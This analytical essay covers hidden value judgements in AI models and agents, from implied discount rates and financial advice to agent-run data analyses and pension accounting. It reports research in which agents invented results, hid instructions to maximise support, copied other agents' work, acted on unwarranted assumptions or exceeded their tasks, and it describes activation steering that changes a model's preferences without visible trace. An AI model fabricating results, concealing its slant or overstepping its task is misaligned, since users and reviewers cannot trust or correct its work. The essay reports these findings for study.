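Other researchers doubt that the choices are consistent enough to describe with one rate. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that in most of the models tested, choices between sooner and later money didn't fit standard discounting. It also found that models obey the basic axioms of rational choice more often when they reason at length before answering. *EconEvals* used each company's default settings, so extended reasoning was off for the Claude models, while GPT-5 reasoned at a medium level. Some of the difference in rates between companies may therefore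 come from a setting that few users would think to check.

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) tested two small versions of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, with a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure impatience. Step-by-step reasoning made the smaller model more impatient and the larger one more patient. Overall, the models discounted the future three to eight times less steeply than people did.

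The same team tested 30 models on investments with a deadline. Each model chose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, and some prompts said the money had to arrive within one to five years. Only the smaller sum could meet those deadlines. The small Qwen model picked the ten-year option about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on which option came first. The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and two versions of GPT-5.4 chose correctly in 95% to 100% of cases, but the smaller Claude models seemed to use a simple rule that failed at longer horizons. The best models can respect a stated deadline, but the test is weak evidence of how they weigh the future when the user gives no deadline.

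### Changing a model's patience

A name gives almost no information about how patient someone is, so the experiment with names is weak evidence that a model's implied rate is hard to move. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models' answers changed when prompts explicitly favoured the present or the future. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later payments when the prompt favoured the future. They adjusted only partly to details about who the user was and where they lived.

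Developers can also change how strongly a model favors the long term without changing the prompt. Rios-Sialer and colleagues located the parts of the small Qwen model that most affect its choices between short-term and long-term options. They then found the direction in its internal activity that separates short-term from long-term answers, and shifted the activity along that direction while the model ran. At the best setting, this raised the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one 3.4-fold, but larger shifts made the text worse.

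*EconEvals* asked for choices about money, while that experiment compared general short-term and long-term answers. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) combines the two. It derived a steering direction from general answers, then had the model advise a user on whether to take money now or more money later. It asked 768 such questions at each setting and reports that the effect carried over to this advice. If the method also works on the large commercial models, a company could make its assistant more or less patient without leaving any sign of the change in the prompt.

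### Advice for a lifetime

People also ask language models how much to save for retirement. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) had 1,000 US adults write the prompts they would send, describing their finances and asking how much to spend and how to invest. The team then simulated whole working lives and retirements. For each simulated year, they sent GPT-5.2 a prompt from a similar respondent, with the simulated person's age, income and savings filled in. They used a second request to turn the advice into amounts, which the simulated person followed.

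Most people would do better by the standards of economic theory if they took this advice. Nearly everyone would own shares through diversified funds and have more than $10,000 in savings by age 30. But to reproduce the advice, a standard economic model needs a yearly discount factor of 1.034, which counts a person's welfare next year 3.4% more than the same welfare this year. That factor corresponds to a pure time preference, δ, of about −3.3% in the formula for the social discount rate. Economists usually assume a discount factor below one.

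That figure isn't comparable with the 4.9% that Fish and colleagues found for GPT-5, an earlier model from the same company, because one rate applies to welfare and the other to money. The first figure may not measure patience, either. GPT-5.2 often recommended round-number savings rates and fixed withdrawals in retirement, such as 4% a year, so its simulated clients died with a lot of money unspent. Economists who look only at the spending can't easily tell a strong concern for the future from a rule of thumb. A more detailed prompt that mentioned life cycle planning and the user's best interests made the advice less dependent on such rules.

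The results were similar for Gemini 3 Flash and for GPT-5.6 Terra, a 2026 model. Google's Gemini 3 models therefore seem to apply a high discount rate when the question is about $100 and a very low one when it is about a lifetime of saving, although the two studies used different Gemini 3 models.

The study also found an effect of gender that a single user could not notice. The team took prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added a sentence such as "I am a man". GPT-5.2 recommended putting more in shares when the added sentence identified the user as a man. This effect accounted for a third of the difference between the advice that men and women received, and what they wrote in their prompts accounted for the rest.

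### Tips, fruit baskets and pay

The tip on a restaurant bill is a simpler example of a missing number. Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, asked six models and 100 Americans to calculate a bill including the tip, without saying how large the tip should be. Gemini 1.5 Pro and the human participants added nearly 20% on average, while GPT-3.5 regularly added less than 10%. On a $100 meal, the waiter would get about $10 less with the lower tip, and a diner who saw only the total might not notice.

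This was one of 30 everyday tasks, and the team ran each 100 times on every model. In 21 of them, all six models differed significantly from the human participants. For instance, three-quarters of the people paid 11% more to buy a fruit basket from a farmers' market instead of a chain store, but most of the models rarely did. The models differed from one another in 27 tasks. The participants were all American, and the models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the study is better evidence that such defaults exist than of what current models would do.

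Fish and colleagues also tested a more explicit conflict. They had a model assign four workers to tasks of different sizes over 30 rounds, and told it to maximise the company's revenue and minimise differences in workers' total pay. They told the model that these goals conflicted but not how to weigh them. Pay depended only on the size of the task, but the most productive worker generated 19 times as much revenue per unit of work as the least productive.

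Suppose the tasks in one round have sizes 10, 20, 30 and 40. Giving the larger tasks to the more productive workers brings in $1,300. If the model instead rotates the tasks so that everyone earns the same, revenue averages $1,000 a round. In the actual test, equal pay cost about 30% of the highest possible revenue. The researchers scored each result from 0, for the most equal pay, to 1, for the most revenue.

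Fifteen of the 16 models scored 0.33 or less, with GPT-4.1 at 0.00 and Claude 4.5 Opus at 0.01. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 0.69. Some of these scores are averages of widely different runs. Every run of Claude 4.1 Opus scored either below 0.4 or above 0.8, so a manager who ran it twice could get opposite pay policies from the same instructions.

The researchers also compared the scores with a survey in which Americans rated the political slant of models' answers. Companies whose models favoured equal pay also tended to have models that respondents saw as leaning Democratic. This suggests that a default in one task may be related to defaults in others, but the comparison covers only four companies.

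Defaults also affect how much risk a model takes for someone else. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that every model it tested has a measurable attitude to risk when the instructions leave the choice open. The paper points out that people who delegate a task can't specify their preferences for every possible decision. It also argues that a model can reason well but choose inconsistently. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, another party could charge it a little for each swap and drain its owner's money.

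A user could correct many of these defaults if the model pointed them out. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) measured how often models state their assumptions when they write code to predict risks in health care, child welfare and employment. The prompt told them to train only on people who hadn't received any treatment or help. That works only if those people are comparable with the ones who had, after accounting for the recorded facts about them. Among responses that used the method correctly, 2.4% from an initial group of models and 21.1% from a group of frontier models stated at least one such assumption.

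Much of the improvement came from one model. On the child welfare task, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 named an assumption in 29 of 30 responses, and the other frontier models did so in 25 of 120. Models can therefore state their assumptions, but most still don't unless asked.

### AI in the actuary's own calculation

Some actuaries want to use AI to estimate the discount rate itself. In the July bulletin of the Society of Actuaries Research Institute (2025), the Brazilian actuary Andrea Mente discusses how this could work for the pensions and other retirement benefits that employers report in their accounts. Brazil follows the international accounting standard for these benefits, which requires the discount rate to match market yields on high-quality bonds that mature when the payments fall due.

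Actuaries in the United States and the European Union usually take those yields from company bonds rated AA or better. They need a yield for every year payments are due, but bonds don't trade at every maturity, and some trade too rarely to have a dependable price. Mente reports that large US consulting firms already use machine learning to fit a smooth curve through the available prices, leaving out unusual bonds and correcting for those that are hard to sell. AI doesn't yet have this role in Brazil. The country has too few company bonds, so actuaries use inflation-linked government bonds, and an auditor could reject a rate based on anything else.

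If the Brazilian market grows, Mente proposes training models on past bond issues and economic data to estimate the curve. Other models could simulate future interest rates to show how sensitive a pension liability is to them. The accounting standard, not AI, would still determine what kind of rate to use. Actuaries would remain responsible for the assumptions, and auditors and sponsoring employers would still examine the result. No accounting standard determines the kind of rate a language model uses to answer a question about $100.

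This is a sensible division of work, but estimating a bond yield still leaves some room for value judgements. Mente suggests a type of neural network whose estimates would be "less sensitive to short-term noise". Somebody has to decide how much of a change in yields counts as noise. For instance, a model that treated half of the 2026 rise in 30-year Treasury yields as noise would use about 5.15% in October. It would value a promise of $100,000 due in 30 years at $22,200, 16% more than at the actual October yield. An auditor who checked only that the rate came from the right bonds would probably accept either rate.

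## AI agents that choose the method of analysis

A language model may supply a single missing interest rate, but an AI agent, which is a language model that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as code and files, may make dozens of such choices. Given a dataset and a question, it decides which records to drop, how to measure each variable, which statistical model to fit and which result to report. Together these choices make up a specification. Two sensible specifications can give opposite answers from the same data, a problem human analysts had long before AI agents did.

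### Red cards and 29 teams

Scientists call the freedom to make these choices "researcher degrees of freedom". Most of the choices are innocent, but they also allow p-hacking, in which a researcher tries one analysis after another until she gets the result she wants. If she runs 20 independent tests for an effect that doesn't exist, each at the usual 5% significance level, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Analyses of a single dataset overlap, so the chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

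Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams the same football data to see how far honest analysts differ. They asked each team whether referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The data covered 2,053 players in the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and every referee those players had met in their careers. Two raters who didn't know the research question graded the players' skin tone from photographs.

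Twenty of the 29 teams found that darker-skinned players got significantly more red cards, and nine found no significant difference. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. If the players with the lightest skin got 4 red cards in every 1,000 games, those with the darkest skin would get about 5.2 by the median estimate, 3.6 by the lowest and 11.6 by the highest. The extremes exaggerate the disagreement, because 26 of the estimates lay between 0.89 and 1.48, and the highest was very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66.

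Much of the variety came from the control variables, the other facts that analysts allow for, such as a player's position or height. Every team allowed for the number of games. The teams drew on 14 other variables, in 21 different combinations. Fourteen optional variables allow 2^14, or 16,384, combinations, not counting the choice of statistical model.

Neither the analysts' prior beliefs about referees, nor their expertise, nor their colleagues' ratings of their methods readily explained the differences. The teams reviewed one another's methods before settling on their final analyses, and they still disagreed.

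### Agents told what to find

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, replaced the human teams with AI agents built on four models, two from Anthropic and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. The agents analysed the football data, a randomised trial of AI help for programmers, and a long-running set of US election surveys. With the surveys, they tested whether ideology and policy views are more closely linked in people who watch more television news. The researchers fixed in advance which quantity each agent had to estimate, so the agents couldn't disagree merely because they were estimating different things.

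The AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 audited the full record of each run. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed. The audit excluded runs that had invented results, estimated the wrong quantity or gave no measure of uncertainty. In earlier trials some agents had recited the published football findings from memory instead of analysing the data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the four analyst models, and its runs passed most often, at 82%. This could mean that it is a better analyst or that it is lenient towards work like its own.

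The agents worked under five sets of instructions.

| What the instructions told the agent | Runs that failed the audit |
|---|---|
| The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
| Nothing about the hypothesis (neutral) | 23% |
| The hypothesis is true, but use sound methods | 22% |
| Search for the strongest defensible support | 53% |
| Maximise the support, however you do it, and keep quiet about this in the report | 57% |

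Agents given the last set of instructions declared the hypothesis supported more often than those given the first, by 34 percentage points for the television question and 66 for the programming trial. Most of this gap came from the instructions to seek confirmation. Agents told to believe the hypothesis differed only modestly from agents told to doubt it. Leaving out the runs that failed the audit narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

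An agent told to find support for a claim is acting on its user's existing preference. In Douglas's terms, that preference plays a direct role, because it serves as a reason to accept the claim. The sceptical instructions play something closer to an indirect role. They told the agent to expect to disconfirm the hypothesis unless the data "overwhelmingly compel" it otherwise, which amounts to demanding stronger evidence. A user can also steer the result without such instructions, by running a neutral agent fifty times and publishing the run she likes best.

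Agents disagree much less when they are given a documented method. Bertran and colleagues gave some agents the documented method of one human team from the football project and let them depart from it where they saw reason to. These agents' estimates clustered around the team's original figure.

### Agents with opposing beliefs

An assigned belief made a larger difference in a study whose agents searched for longer. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents one paragraph stating a belief, for or against, that real researchers hold. The agents studied how immigration affects public support for the welfare state, whether coffee is good or bad for people, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the mix of gut bacteria is linked to body weight. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had the same instruction to analyse the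 data rigorously. Each fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, with its earlier results in view, and then chose one of the hundred to report.

Agents assigned a favourable view of immigration tended to report that it increases support for the welfare state, and those assigned a hostile view tended to report that it reduces it. Their average estimates were 0.020 apart. Among 42 teams of human researchers who had analysed the same surveys, the gap between those who favoured immigration and those who opposed it was 0.028, so the agents reproduced 72% of it (the figures are rounded). A gap of 0.028 means the two camps differed by 2.8 points on how much support changes when the immigrant share rises by one point. When the study's researchers scrambled the immigration data to remove any real relationship, a gap of 0.008 remained between the two groups of agents. The agents also split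 along the lines of their assigned beliefs on the other three questions.

Miao and colleagues recorded every model the agents fitted, which shows how the two sides' results diverged. After the first round the results were almost identical. Then two agents with opposite views each got a small negative estimate from a simple model. The agent assigned the hostile view treated it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The other attributed it to differences between countries and added controls for them.

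The two sides also came to measure immigration differently. Analyses that used the stock of immigrants, the number already living in a country, rarely gave a positive effect, while those that used the flow of new arrivals often did. Agents assigned the favourable view used the flow more often and the stock less. Both sides tended to pick a final result from their hundred results that suited the assigned belief.

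Reviewers who saw only a summary of the final analysis passed most of the reports. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 (86%), at similar rates for both sides. In a sample of 40, at least two of three human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field passed 31 (78%). The human reviewers often disagreed, so a pass is only moderate evidence that an analysis is sound. A reader who relied on this kind of review wouldn't have noticed the slant.

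The two studies seem to conflict over how much a belief matters partly because they measured different things. Bertran and colleagues counted how many agents declared support, while Miao and colleagues compared the average size of the reported effects. The amount of searching may also matter, since the agents with opposing beliefs hadn't diverged after one round either. If that is the explanation, a belief has little influence on a single analysis and much more on an agent that sees each result before deciding what to try next. Human researchers usually work this way too, but agents make it fast and cheap, at about 15 minutes and $1.68 for a hundred models.

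### 150 agents and one fund

Agents disagree even when nobody assigns them a belief. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, followed the design of a project in which 164 teams of finance researchers tested six hypotheses about how well a market works. They gave 150 Claude agents every trade and quote from 2015 to 2024 in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 index, about seven billion rows. The experiment took 25 hours and cost $1,558, whereas the human project took the equivalent of 27 years' work. The agents worked in sealed environments because, in unsealed trial runs, some had found and copied other agents' results.

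One hypothesis concerned the volume of trading. Agents that counted dollars found that it rose by 6.1% a year, and agents that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6%. Dollar volume is the number of shares traded multiplied by their price, so both figures can be right if the price rose by about 11% a year. The choice between dollars and shares explained 95% of the variance in the agents' answers. On market efficiency, agents that based their measure on the correlation between successive price changes still got opposite trends. Those that ignored the correlation's sign found a rise of 1.6% a year, and those that took account of it found a fall of 0.6%.

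An agent's choice of method depended heavily on the model it ran on. To measure efficiency, 87% of the agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 used that correlation, while every agent running Claude Opus 4.6 used the variance ratio. In a further check, 34 of 35 agents running OpenAI's models measured volume by counting shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. Someone who picks a model for this work is therefore also picking a method, probably without knowing it, much as a pension board that hires an actuarial firm takes on the firm's habits.

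The agents' agreement could also mislead users into thinking there was no choice to make. All 150 fitted a straight-line trend to the data, and none tried working with relative changes, as most of the human teams (58%) had. The wording of the task may have encouraged a trend line.

Gao and Xiao then tested whether review would bring the agents' answers closer together. AI reviewers commented on each report, and the agents revised their work. Although 42% of the agents changed how they measured something, the spread of answers stayed almost the same. Across the six hypotheses, 28% of agents moved towards the middle estimate and 36% moved away from it.

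The spread shrank only after the agents read the five reports with the highest ratings. Among agents that ended up using the same kind of measure, it fell by 80% to 99%, largely through imitation. When measuring volume, 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. If the top reports had contained a convincing argument for one measure, most agents should have moved in the same direction. This was one round of review with simple instructions, so a better process might do more. For now, agreement among agents that have read each other's work is weak evidence that they have found the right method.

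### When an open choice is a value judgement

Agents that count dollars and agents that count shares have read the word "volume" differently, and a clearer question would remove the difference. They don't disagree about what matters or who should bear a cost. Some open choices in the football project had a factual answer. Several teams controlled for a player's club, but the data gave only his club at the time of collection, which may not be the club he played for when he got a red card. Whether that control helps or misleads is a difficult question of method, but not a moral one.

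A choice of method can become a value judgement because of how people use the result, if evidence can't settle the choice and someone can foresee who will gain or lose. Suppose a government has promised to raise its tax on share trading only if trading has grown, and the dollar value of trades has risen but the number of shares traded has not. An analyst would trigger the increase by reporting the dollar value and prevent it by reporting the number of shares. If the analyst knows this and the law doesn't define trading, the choice of measure helps to decide whether traders pay more tax.

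The choice between the stock and the flow of immigrants is harder to classify. A researcher may sensibly pick the flow because she thinks people respond to recent change. An agent that picks the flow because the result supports its assigned belief is biased, and so is a researcher who picks it to support her own. All three would publish the same method and estimate.

A pension valuation can involve both kinds of choice. Suppose four agents value the $8,000-a-year pension from the earlier example of outdated life expectancy data. They make different assumptions about how long the pension will last, and they use a discount rate of either 7% or 5.5%, which is close to the Treasury yield in October 2026.

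| Discount rate | Pension lasts 20 years | Pension lasts 22 years |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | $84,800 | $88,500 |
| 5.5% | $95,600 | $100,700 |

The four totals differ by up to $15,900. Better data on how long retirees live could settle which column to use. The choice of row depends on what the valuation is for and, if it sets contributions, on who should bear the risk that investments do badly. Someone who saw only the totals couldn't tell how much of the difference came from each choice.

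The experiments with AI analysts mostly vary points of method, so the spread in their results doesn't measure how far agents differ in their values. The agents' different choices don't correspond to different moral outlooks, any more than the 21 combinations of control variables in the football study do. The experiments that assign beliefs to agents don't show what values agents apply when they aren't assigned any, because the researchers wrote the beliefs. The interest rates implied by models' financial advice are better evidence of those values.

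Other findings probably carry over to the choice of a discount rate, because they don't depend on the choice being morally neutral. The agents settled the open choices by themselves, the underlying model strongly affected how they did so, and reviewers of the finished reports couldn't see what had driven the result. But none of these teams asked agents to value a pension or decide who should bear a cost. Agents might also vary less on such a task, because they could all copy the 7% that is typical of US plans. The value judgement would then be harder to notice, since the agents' agreement would make the rate look like a fact.

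### How often agents ask first

An agent can avoid burying a value judgement by asking its user to make it. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, October 2025) reports tests of nine models on office and computer tasks, including 30 with ambiguous or missing details. On average, the agents set out to act on unwarranted assumptions in 74% of those tasks. In one example, an agent assumes its user is a citizen with a disability, which lowers the user's tax bill.

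Models tested since then vary widely in how often they ask for missing information. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from the instructions for longer tasks to make 285 incomplete versions, and let the agents question a simulated user. GPT-5.2 asked something in 97% of its trials on one group of tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked anything on a group of software repairs. The agents also responded to what they were told about the user's time. Over 300 trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when the instructions described the user as waiting to help, and 124 when they described a busy executive.

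Most of these tests remove something the agent needs to succeed. A missing discount rate is different, because an agent can finish the valuation with any rate. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) included a comparable case in *AM-BENCH*. They took 48 tasks and left out or blurred the goal, the context (such as which source to use) or the constraints (rules about what the agent may do). They ran five models in four harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools, for 20,160 runs in total. The table shows the average results when the instructions were complete and when one kind of information was missing.

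| Instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the rules | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| No goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| No context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| No constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents that weren't given a goal usually failed to finish, which a user would notice. Agents that weren't given the constraints finished as often as those with complete instructions, but broke the unstated rules in 95% of runs. That figure partly reflects the test's design, since agents can't be expected to follow rules they haven't been told. It is more informative that the agents seldom asked for clarification. Across all the incomplete versions, they did so in 26.6% of runs in one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to every question the agents did ask would have raised the share of runs that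 kept to the unstated rules only from 4.7% to 9.4%.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 2,208 instructions for routine work on software systems, such as deleting old files. Some instructions were exact, while others referred to "the old one" when several things fitted the description. In 56% to 68% of the runs in which the agents acted, depending on the model and the software around it, they changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required. They were only slightly less likely to act when there were signs that a mistake would spread to a shared system. The researchers had switched off the prompts that ask a person to confirm each step, so the results describe agents working unsupervised.

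The newest models are much more careful when something alerts them to a problem. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (November 2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues gave agents tasks such as cancelling a named customer's flight reservation. When the search displayed one matching record but reported that there were two, 23 of 36 earlier agents went ahead in more than half of their runs. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra always looked up the second record and never went ahead. But when the search returned only the first match and the agents had no way of knowing about the second customer, the same three models went ahead in 93% to 100% of runs.

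An agent that values a pension is better placed, because it can know from its training that people dispute the discount rate. Still, little in the task would remind it of the dispute. A spreadsheet accepts 7% without an error, and last year's report probably used the same figure. If agents treat a missing rate as they treat a missing record, an agent may ask which rate to use when a file gives the liability at two rates, but may carry on without asking when the file gives only one.

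## Who should set the parameter, and how the choice can be shown

When an AI agent uses the only discount rate in the file, people who rely on its valuation may object that they can't see that anyone chose a rate, that the choice wasn't the agent's to make, or that nobody is accountable for it. Calls for transparency or human oversight often combine these demands for visibility, authority and accountability, but a remedy can meet one and miss the others. A report that prints "discount rate: 7%" makes the rate visible even if software picked it. A board that sets the rate in a closed meeting has the authority to set it, but the public can't see its reasons. An actuary who signs a valuation without thinking about the rate is formally accountable for a choice that nobody knowingly made.

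### The second figure in US valuations

Since February 2023, US actuaries who value a pension plan to help set its contributions have had to report a second liability figure. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Measuring Pension Obligations and Determining Pension Plan Costs or Contributions* (2021) calls it the low-default-risk obligation measure. It covers the pensions members have earned so far, discounted at the yield on very safe bonds whose payments roughly match the pensions in timing. Acceptable rates include Treasury yields, the rates implied by what insurers charge to take over pensions, and the yields on company or municipal bonds in the top two rating grades. The actuary can't raise the rate to reflect the risk that the government might default. She must explain her choice of rate and comment on what the figure means for the plan's funding, its contributions and the security of members'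 pensions.

Robert North had done something similar voluntarily. As chief actuary of New York City's retirement system for 24 years, until late 2014, he disclosed a liability based on market values in his yearly work, according to McCaulay (2017).

The low-default-risk liability can be much larger than the funding liability. Los Angeles Fire and Police Pensions reported a funding liability of $27.6 billion and a low-default-risk liability of $41.9 billion for June 2024. It says the $14.3 billion difference can be thought of as the "expected savings" from holding a diversified portfolio instead of safe bonds.

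That explanation closely follows wording that the National Institute on Retirement Security (NIRS, 2023) suggested for actuaries' reports. NIRS and three other groups that support public pension plans, including NASRA, prepared a toolkit for the new rule. In *What the Low-Default-Risk Obligation Measure (LDROM) Is… And What It Is Not* (NIRS, 2023), the groups object that almost no public plan intends to hold only bonds, and that the figure will fluctuate with bond yields. They also say that a plan with fewer assets than the second liability may still be able to pay its pensions, and that critics may use the figure to mislead the public.

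Larry Pollack, who co-wrote the paper that split the actuarial task force, thinks the toolkit itself is misleading. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he imagines an employer that promises a worker $5,000 in 20 years. A Treasury bond making that payment costs $2,000, but an actuary who discounts at 7% reports a cost of $1,292. Pollack says the $708 difference is the value of a guarantee that future taxpayers provide without being paid for it.

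At rates of 7% and 4%, the present values of the $100,000 promise differ by $19,800. NIRS would call that difference savings, and Pollack would call it a hidden cost. A reader would learn more from being told that paying $19,800 less today leaves an even chance that the money will fall short. The Actuarial Standards Board says that the figure at the lower rate gives a more complete picture of a plan's funding but isn't meant to be the "right" liability.

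The second figure shows one alternative, but it does little for authority or accountability. Nobody has to vote on it, and Pollack points out that it has no required effect on contributions or accounts. Actuaries also don't have to report what a year's new pensions would cost at the safer rate, which a board would need to know to consider changing its contributions.

### Has disclosure changed any decisions?

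There is little direct evidence on whether the second figure has influenced any board. The average assumed return in Giesecke's data for 2023 was almost the same as Equable Institute's average for 2026. This doesn't prove that boards ignored the figure, because the two averages cover different sets of plans and rising bond yields have weakened the case for lowering the assumed return.

The best indirect evidence that disclosure affects decisions comes from GASB's Statement 68. Munnell's *GASB 68 Reallocates State Pension Liabilities to Cities* explains that the rule moved pension shortfalls from the footnotes to employers' balance sheets and made employers in shared plans report their part of the debt. Although the rule didn't change what anyone owed, *The economic consequences of GASB financial statement disclosure* found that counties reporting their pension debt for the first time cut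 spending compared with counties that already reported it. Welfare spending and payroll each fell by 6%, and the number of employees by 1.9%, according to University at Buffalo's *How a pension disclosure regulation reduced public welfare spending*. An earlier working paper by Naughton et al. (2019) found that municipalities spent more if they reported an asset under the new rule and less if they reported a liability.

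Disclosure can therefore change decisions, but these counties responded partly by spending less on welfare. Deciding whether poorer residents should bear the cost of pension debt is also a value judgement, and the new number on the balance sheet didn't make that judgement visible. The second liability figure will probably have a weaker effect than Statement 68, because it appears in actuaries' reports and may never reach a government's own accounts.

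Bond investors may not put much pressure on governments either. The Manhattan Institute's *Bad Accounting Can't Make Public Pension Funding Shortfall Crisis Add Up* argues that reported shortfalls matter partly because buyers of municipal bonds see them. But Cuny et al. (2022) note that individuals hold about 70% of these bonds, directly or through funds, and that only 0.10% have historically defaulted, so few investors have much reason to study the accounts. Earlier research found that investors didn't react to governments' annual reports, although newer data show more trading around their release.

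### Showing one alternative or thousands

A sensitivity table repeats a calculation with one setting changed. GASB's Statement 67 requires plans to report their shortfall at their own discount rate and at rates one percentage point higher and lower, as Pew's *Foundation for Public Pensions Risk Reporting* (2024) notes. Because only the rate changes, readers can see its effect on the shortfall. The low-default-risk figure is harder to compare with the funding liability because the actuary may also use a different method of assigning pensions to years of service, or different assumptions about members.

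A plan that uses a 6.88% discount rate also has to show its shortfall at 5.88% and 7.88%, but that range can leave out the rate critics want. In October 2026, 20-year Treasuries yielded 5.51%, which is below the lowest rate shown, and the gap was far wider when Treasury yields were under 3%. The table also shows only how the shortfall changes with the rate and doesn't give the trustees' reasons for choosing theirs.

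AI agents make it easy to vary many settings at once. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested whether language models show anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. She ran 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other settings. Depending on the combination, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a check on one another.

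Vaccaro wants researchers to register their plans before collecting data, including the exact version of the model, the full text of the prompts, the rules for excluding answers, and how many prompts they tried while preparing the experiment. A city that used agents to value its pensions could register similar details. If the treasurer had tried fifteen prompts before publishing one result, anyone who read the record would have a reason to ask about the other results.

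Registration suits the forecast of investment returns, because that forecast shouldn't depend on the size of the resulting bill. It suits the final choice of discount rate less well, because trustees are entitled to consider what a rate would cost people, as Sacramento's did, provided they say so. A board could therefore register its forecast before seeing the contributions it would require, then choose its margin for caution in public.

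Running many analyses won't help if most agents copy 7% from last year's report. Publishing all the results with their prompts would let a careful reader discover the copying, but it wouldn't show who had the right to choose 7%.

### Who is entitled to choose

Fjørtoft (2023), in *Inductive Risk and the Legitimacy of Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, asks when unelected bodies such as central banks and regulators may make decisions on their own. These bodies often defend their independence by saying that their work is purely technical. Fjørtoft replies that the argument from inductive risk applies to them as well as to scientists, so a claim to be value-free is a poor general justification for their power.

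He proposes a scale instead. The more likely a body is to be wrong, and the more serious its mistakes would be, the more it needs to draw on the public's values. If mistakes are unlikely and would not be serious, it may be enough for the experts to be open about their judgements. He puts central banks in the middle, and Frontex, the EU's border agency, near the top, because migration is hard to predict and the agency's mistakes directly affect migrants.

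In a pension valuation, looking up the Treasury yield for a given year would be at the bottom of this scale. Setting contributions based on a 20-year forecast of returns would be much higher because the forecast is very uncertain and its errors cost taxpayers or workers large sums. GASB is harder to place. Its rule governs only what governments report, and Fjørtoft thinks bodies with only advisory power can do less damage. But if new disclosures led counties to cut welfare spending, an accounting rule can have serious consequences too.

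One objection is that judging how risky a body's work is also involves inductive risk. Fjørtoft answers that he offers a standard for assessing institutions, not a procedure for officials. This only partly answers the objection, because somebody has to apply the standard before it can change anything. Others might say that high stakes are a reason to keep politics out. He replies that experts can be independent without being free of values. Nobody would vote on the forecast itself, and the public's values would play only what Douglas calls an indirect role. Following the philosopher Andrew Schroeder, he suggests that surveys or public forums could help identify those values.

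Pensions raise a problem that this approach doesn't solve, because today's public benefits from low contributions and the taxpayers of 2046 can't be surveyed. The Reason Foundation's *Depoliticizing public employee pension plans* warns that budget pressure tempts lawmakers into decisions that harm pension plans in the long run. Fjørtoft describes the same concern about interest rates, which politicians might manipulate for short-term gain if a central bank didn't set them.

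Lawmakers could choose the principle in advance and leave others to apply it. Suppose a law required contributions to have at least a 65% chance of being enough. With an expected return of 7% and a standard deviation of 12 points, the discount rate would be 6%. Lawmakers would have made the value judgement, and the actuary would supply the forecast. But a board that wanted to pay less could press the actuary to raise the forecast. A forecast of 8% would allow a discount rate of about 7% under the same law, so someone outside the board would have to check the forecast for the rule to work.

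Turnbull (2022), in *Pensions, today and tomorrow*, writes that actuaries should work out what would follow from each pension policy. They shouldn't recommend how to divide the burden between rich and poor or between generations, because that choice belongs to elected representatives. His essay includes an example that shows what a pension costs without saying who should pay for it. Someone who saves from 25 to 65 for a pension of half their income, paid for 20 years, needs to save less than 9% of their income if savings earn 3.5% a year above inflation. If savings lose 2% a year after inflation, they need to save about half.

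US actuaries have a wider role. When an actuary selects a method for setting contributions, the Actuarial Standards Board requires her to consider the balance between secure benefits, fairness between generations and stable contributions. At least one commenter on the draft doubted that this was always appropriate, but the board kept the requirement. In many cases she must also describe how she considered this balance.

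Turnbull's division of labour is the better rule for the final decision, since an actuary's training gives her no special right to decide what today's taxpayers owe later ones. But it still leaves her more influence than he acknowledges, because she chooses which policies to compare. If she shows a board only 6.75% and 7%, she has already ruled out a contribution based on safe yields. The American requirement at least makes her explain her thinking, which the trustees can then reject.

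### What a signature has to mean

Even if an entitled person has chosen the rate openly, a valuation can still go wrong, and someone has to answer for it. The Actuary's *Actuarial Judgment Elevated* (2026) argues that a human should sign work that AI has helped with, because a professional association can punish an actuary but not an algorithm. In a May 2026 bulletin from the Society of Actuaries Research Institute, Dave Dillon similarly proposes treating AI as "a tool, not an author of record".

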